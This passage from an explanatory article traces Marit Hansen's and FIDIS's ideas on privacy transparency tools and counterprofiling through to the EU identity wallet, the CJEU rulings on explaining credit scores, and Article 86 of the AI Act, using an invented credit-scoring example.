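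Large companies now let people download their data, a function that hardly existed when Hansen gave her lecture. Karegar found that people seldom used such functions and seemed not to know their rights, much as the PRIME tests had shown years earlier. *Enable Exploration of Data Exports* summarises later tests in which most participants wanted to look through their data and filter some of it out before passing it to another service. They said a tool like the Data Track would help.

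In *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access*, Borem and colleagues (2024) had 33 participants explore their own data exports from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. Participants wanted to learn about their own habits or about how the company collected and used their data, but often couldn't do so from the exports. Some enjoyed the memories that old records brought back, while other records shocked or angered them. Many then wanted the company to erase only part of their data. For that they would need a tool that lets them make a request about a particular record, as the Data Track's correction and deletion buttons were designed to do.

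In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the right of access as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a controller could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The GDPR as it stood didn't require people to give a reason for asking. The European Parliament and the Council had to agree to the change before it could take effect.

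### Similar functions in public systems

Legislation provides for functions close to those in Hansen's 2008 design in two public systems. The first is the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving identity and other attributes, which Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every member state to provide by late December 2026. Germany's 2021 law on modernising public registers provides for the second, the Datenschutzcockpit ("data protection cockpit"), which lets people see what data public authorities have exchanged about them using their personal identification number.

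| Function in the 2008 design | What the wallet must offer | What the law provides for in the Datenschutzcockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose single facts and use pseudonyms | Both | Neither |
| See what went to whom | A log of transactions made through the wallet | Transfers between authorities that use the identification number |
| Keep a copy of the agreed terms | Not among the log's required functions | No |
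| See what the recipient holds | Not among the log's required functions | Data held in the registers |
| Request erasure | Yes | No |
| Complain to the supervisory authority | Yes, about suspicious or unlawful requests for data | No |

The wallet comes closer to the Data Track, because people can go straight from a record of a disclosure to an erasure request or a report to the authority. But its log leaves out the terms under which they disclosed the data, so it gives them less to rely on in a dispute. The log also covers only what passes through the wallet, so it doesn't include an address typed into an ordinary web form.

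The Datenschutzcockpit is more like the Belgian and Norwegian register services that Hansen cited in 2008. It draws on the authorities' own records, so people can learn about transfers they took no part in. It keeps the data only while the person is using it, which avoids the permanent central collection that worried the Data Track's test users. These similarities don't show that the drafters of either law drew on Hansen or PRIME, since they could have derived a log and an erasure button from the data protection rules themselves.

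## How does this work bear on demands for transparency in algorithmic systems?

The wallet and the Datenschutzcockpit let people see which data were transferred, but neither helps them find out how an organisation uses data to judge them, for example by calculating a credit score. In her chapter in *The Future of Identity in the Information Society*, Hansen had asked for transparency about the "used algorithms and tools" at every stage, from the first observation to the decision.

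### From data to a decision

Different organisations may carry out the stages, and the decision may affect one person or a whole group. In this invented example, Ben wants to pay for a washing machine in instalments.

| Stage | What happens | What Ben would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The retailer records that he orders at one in the morning | That it keeps the time and passes it on |
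| Linking | A credit agency adds a recent change of address from another source | Which sources it combined, and whether both records are his |
| Analysis | The agency's software finds that 12% of night-time customers who have just moved fail to pay, against 4% of all customers | Which attributes count, and how much |
| Decision | The retailer refuses instalments to anyone with a risk above 10% | Where the limit is and who set it |

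If Ben could see only his data, he would find two true facts and nothing to correct. He was refused because of the 12% figure and the 10% limit. The figure may well be right for the group, but 88 out of 100 people in it pay their bills. FIDIS calls this a non-distributive group profile, which describes the group without being true of every member.

Hansen didn't design a tool for the analysis stage. Her news feed came closest, as she wanted to extend it to warnings about new ways of analysing data, for instance when rules for interpreting the data became publicly available. She also hoped that users would be able to trace processing back through several parties, find the error behind a wrong inference and make sure that every party corrected it. That would help Ben if the agency had attributed somebody else's change of address to him, but not if the statistic used against him was accurate.

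### Guessing the profile from outside

Others in FIDIS had focused on the analysis stage. In 2006 Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Martin Meints of the ULD edited a report on "ambient intelligence", surroundings full of sensors and networked devices that adapt to people automatically. The report defined transparency-enhancing technologies as tools for anticipating the profiles that others may apply to a person.

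Under that definition, as FIDIS later quoted it, the user needs their own data, a profiling program and outside sources that give some insight into what the controller is doing. The user can then do some "counterprofiling", working out how the controller is likely to classify them.

Ben could try a crude version by hand, filling his basket by day and by night to see when the retailer offers him instalments. If the offer disappears after midnight, he has learned something about how the retailer treats him. But he can't easily test the effect of his change of address, and he can't see who else buys the score or whether the agency will change its software next week.

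Hansen's chapter gives two reasons for not building on this definition. First, the definition was too narrow, because there are many other kinds of transparency. Second, a user who relies on counterprofiling alone can probably never estimate accurately what others can or will do with the data, especially if they refuse to disclose anything. Ben's difficulties fit the second reason, but a guess can be useful without being accurate about everything. For example, Ben might order in the afternoon.

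FIDIS also found that a user may need data about other people to imitate a company's profiling properly. If someone has "statistical twins", people who resemble them closely and have disclosed more, a company can use what it knows about the twins to fill the gaps in that person's profile. A program that reproduced this inference would need the twins' data too. Using this data to protect the user's privacy could invade the twins' privacy, even if the data were anonymised, because a sufficiently detailed profile can identify a person.

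FIDIS therefore considered a reduced version covering only the logic of the processing, perhaps with sources that don't intrude on anyone. This is close to what Hansen wanted to know about algorithms, but the user would have to get most of the information from the controller.

### The case for Hildebrandt's approach

Hildebrandt was concerned with profiling, which Hansen's identity manager handles badly. FIDIS's *Workshop on Ambient Law* (2007), a planning record, notes that a company may build a profile from other people's data or from anonymised data. The person it later applies the profile to may then have no claim under data protection law to see how it was made. Privacy tools of the time dealt with personal data but did not cover the knowledge that companies derived from it.

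In Ben's case, the agency could have calculated the 12% figure without any data about him, so keeping every past purchase secret would not have prevented it. The agency would need only two facts about him to apply the figure. He could try to withhold them, but he would first have to know that they mattered, and he couldn't learn that from a complete copy of his own data.

The workshop papers describe two dangers for people who don't know how others classify them. One is unfair discrimination, for example in prices. The other is what the legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls the autonomy trap, in which a company uses a detailed profile to steer people who are unaware of it. Disclosing less data doesn't fully protect people from either danger. The papers proposed a program that would act for the user, detect which types of profile might apply, and warn of any disadvantage.

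The concept also broadened. By 2009 FIDIS had a provisional definition, quoted in Hedbom's survey, with two types. Type A covers legal and technical instruments that give people access to the processing, so that knowledge passes from the controller to the data subject. Type B covers instruments for counterprofiling.

Hansen objected to the 2006 wording because it covered only anticipating profiles. Type A meets much of that objection, since the user no longer has to rely on guesswork. Hedbom, a researcher close to Hansen, still found the definition too narrow because FIDIS remained mainly interested in profiling, but he kept counterprofiling as one of the three functions in his own definition. Two years later, Fischer-Hübner, also close to Hansen, still listed it as one of four in *Transparency enhancing tools, HCI for policy display & informed consent* (2011).

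### What FIDIS recommended instead

FIDIS addressed the dispute in *A Vision of Ambient Law* (2007), a report on building legal rules into the technology they are meant to regulate. Its chapter on privacy and transparency technologies concludes that accurately anticipating profiles is "highly unrealistic". Organisations value the data and algorithms they hold and will restrict access to them, mainly to protect trade secrets but also for data protection reasons. Even people with good tools would have less power than the organisations profiling them.

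The chapter recommends that data subjects and supervisory authorities enforce the right of access, including the right to know the logic involved in automated processing. People would also need training to interpret the tools' output. FIDIS found no transparency tools for group profiles, apart from general information from consumer organisations. Privacy policies helped little because they were static and general, while the content and purpose of profiles changed constantly.

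The conclusion in this passage is best treated as FIDIS's, though Hansen may well have written some of the text. According to the workshop record, Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University were to edit the report, and the ULD, listed under its English abbreviation ICPP, was to handle the technical assessment with the security company Sirrix. The record names Meints as the ULD's participant and gives no final list of authors for this chapter. However, several passages match Hansen's 2008 chapter almost word for word, including the advice to turn to supervisory authorities, courts or politics when transparency offers no real choice.

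The report also contains conflicting positions on how much data organisations should collect. In the executive summary, FIDIS says that ambient intelligence can't develop under the existing data protection framework and calls for the law to be revised. In the technical chapter, data minimisation ranks above transparency alone, as it does for Hansen. Workshop participants had not settled the question, since some doubted that surroundings could stay intelligent if people withheld their data.

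FIDIS imagined a personal device that would monitor how the environment anticipated its user's wishes. The device would learn when to alert the user, who could go along with the environment, behave differently or complain about an unjust criterion. FIDIS admitted that this was largely theoretical and that only some components existed. Its closing recommendations include effective rights to contest the application of profiles and interfaces that explain profiling without overwhelming people with information.

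### From the user's tool to the designer's duty

A program on Ben's computer can't make the credit agency's software explainable if that software wasn't designed to be. After her chapter, Hansen worked increasingly on requirements for the organisation's own systems. Camenisch, Crispo and colleagues included two of her papers on "privacy protection goals" in the conference volume *Privacy and Identity Management for Life*. One was her invited talk on the ten worst mistakes in system design, and the other, written with Harald Zwingelberg, applied the goals to electronic identity systems.

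The goals follow the pattern of information security, where engineers work towards confidentiality, integrity and availability. Privacy adds three more:

- **Unlinkability** means that organisations can't connect data across different purposes and contexts.
- **Transparency** means that those concerned can understand and reconstruct the processing, including its legal and organisational side.
- **Intervenability** means that people can act on the processing, for example by correcting data or objecting.

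Hansen developed the goals with others. Martin Rost, a colleague at the ULD, and Andreas Pfitzmann had published on such goals in 2009.

In Ben's case, unlinkability would keep the time of his order out of the credit file. Transparency would require the agency to document its software well enough for an auditor to reconstruct the score, and intervenability would require a way for Ben to challenge the refusal. In 2008 Hansen already wanted users to be able to act on what they learned, but she treated this as part of the purpose of transparency tools. As a separate goal, intervenability is something designers can build and auditors can check.

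The goals can also conflict. An agency that keeps detailed records to explain every score holds more data that somebody could link. Designers have to weigh the goals against each other, much as Hansen weighed the Data Track's benefits against the danger of collecting so much data in one place.

Hansen was also one of seven authors of a report for ENISA, the European Union's agency for network and information security. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) found that privacy technologies had worked in research and pilot projects but, apart from exceptions such as encryption, had not become a normal part of system design. Engineers generally ignored privacy when they built the functions that customers had ordered. Hansen and her colleagues argued that the technologies need to be rooted in a strategy for governing data. They described privacy by design as a process that includes an organisation's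 procedures and business model, with defined objectives and a way to evaluate the result.

In a passage of the report that bears on Hildebrandt's concern, Danezis and colleagues note that data which don't relate to any single individual may still affect people's privacy, because someone could use them to discriminate against a group. Some authors therefore speak of "privacy-relevant data" instead of personal data. This wider term covers the agency's 12% figure, so a designer would have to consider the figure before the agency applied it to anyone.

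They also report that European data protection authorities lacked the capacity to monitor processing systematically or to penalise wrongdoing. This is a problem for a strategy that relies on authorities to enforce the rules on processing that individuals can't see. They call for serious sanctions, better incentives, and development tools that make privacy features easier to build.

Data protection by design has been a legal duty since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The European Commission had already included that duty in the draft law that the ENISA report discusses, so the report can't have been its origin. The report was meant to show engineers how to comply with it.

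### Statements by bodies to which Hansen belonged

As state commissioner, Hansen is also responsible for freedom of information, and so belongs to the conference of Germany's information commissioners. In an October 2018 position paper on algorithms in public administration, the conference called on public bodies to publish meaningful and generally understandable information about the algorithms they use. This was to include the categories of input and output data, the logic with its formulas and weightings, and the possible consequences of the decisions.

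Such publication would let everyone see how an authority's system works, whether or not it had made a decision about them. Ben would learn how much a recent move counts before he applied for anything, which is what counterprofiling was meant to achieve. The demand applied only to public bodies, though, so a credit agency could have ignored it.

Hansen was one of the 16 members of the Data Ethics Commission, which the German government set up in 2018. In its opinion of October 2019, the commission proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems, based on how much harm they could do. The least harmful systems would need no special rules, and the most dangerous would be banned. In between, duties would increase with the risk, from publishing a risk assessment to approval in advance and continuous supervision. The commission also wanted some of the people affected to receive an explanation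 of their individual result.

The European Commission mentioned the German commission's five-level scheme in its 2020 white paper on artificial intelligence, the year before it proposed the AI Act. Little can be inferred from this about the influence of Hansen's early research, because 16 people agreed on the German commission's opinion and it covered much more than privacy tools. Both documents are consistent with her view that people need to know about algorithms as well as data, but neither shows which passages were hers.

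### What an affected person can now demand

FIDIS had put its hopes in the right to know the logic of automated processing. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information" about that logic when a controller makes an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. For years it was unclear how much controllers had to disclose.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

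The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell Ben that he would have fallen below the retailer's limit if he had ordered during the day or lived at his address for longer. A user who counterprofiles tries to guess this. Here the controller has to supply the answer, so the user doesn't need a profiling program or other people's data, but has to trust that the answer is true.

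The Court had held in December 2023, in case C-634/21 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. This answers the argument that a credit agency only calculates scores and leaves the decisions to its customers. Otherwise Ben could have been left without an explanation, if the retailer didn't know the logic and the agency didn't have to explain it.

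Trade secrets, which FIDIS expected to be the main obstacle, don't automatically block an access request. If a controller relies on them, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles Hedbom's idea of a proxy who examines the information on the data subject's behalf. In Schleswig-Holstein, the supervisory authority would be the ULD.

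The 1995 Directive already included the right to know the logic of automated processing, so the resemblance to Hansen's 2008 demand is not evidence of influence.

Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

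Article 86 applies only where European law doesn't already provide such a right. It is therefore most useful when a person made the decision with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR's rule is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee of the retailer had refused Ben after looking at his score along with other papers, Ben might have had to rely on the AI Act.

Under the Act as adopted, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Postponing those rules would in effect postpone the right too, because the right depends on that classification.
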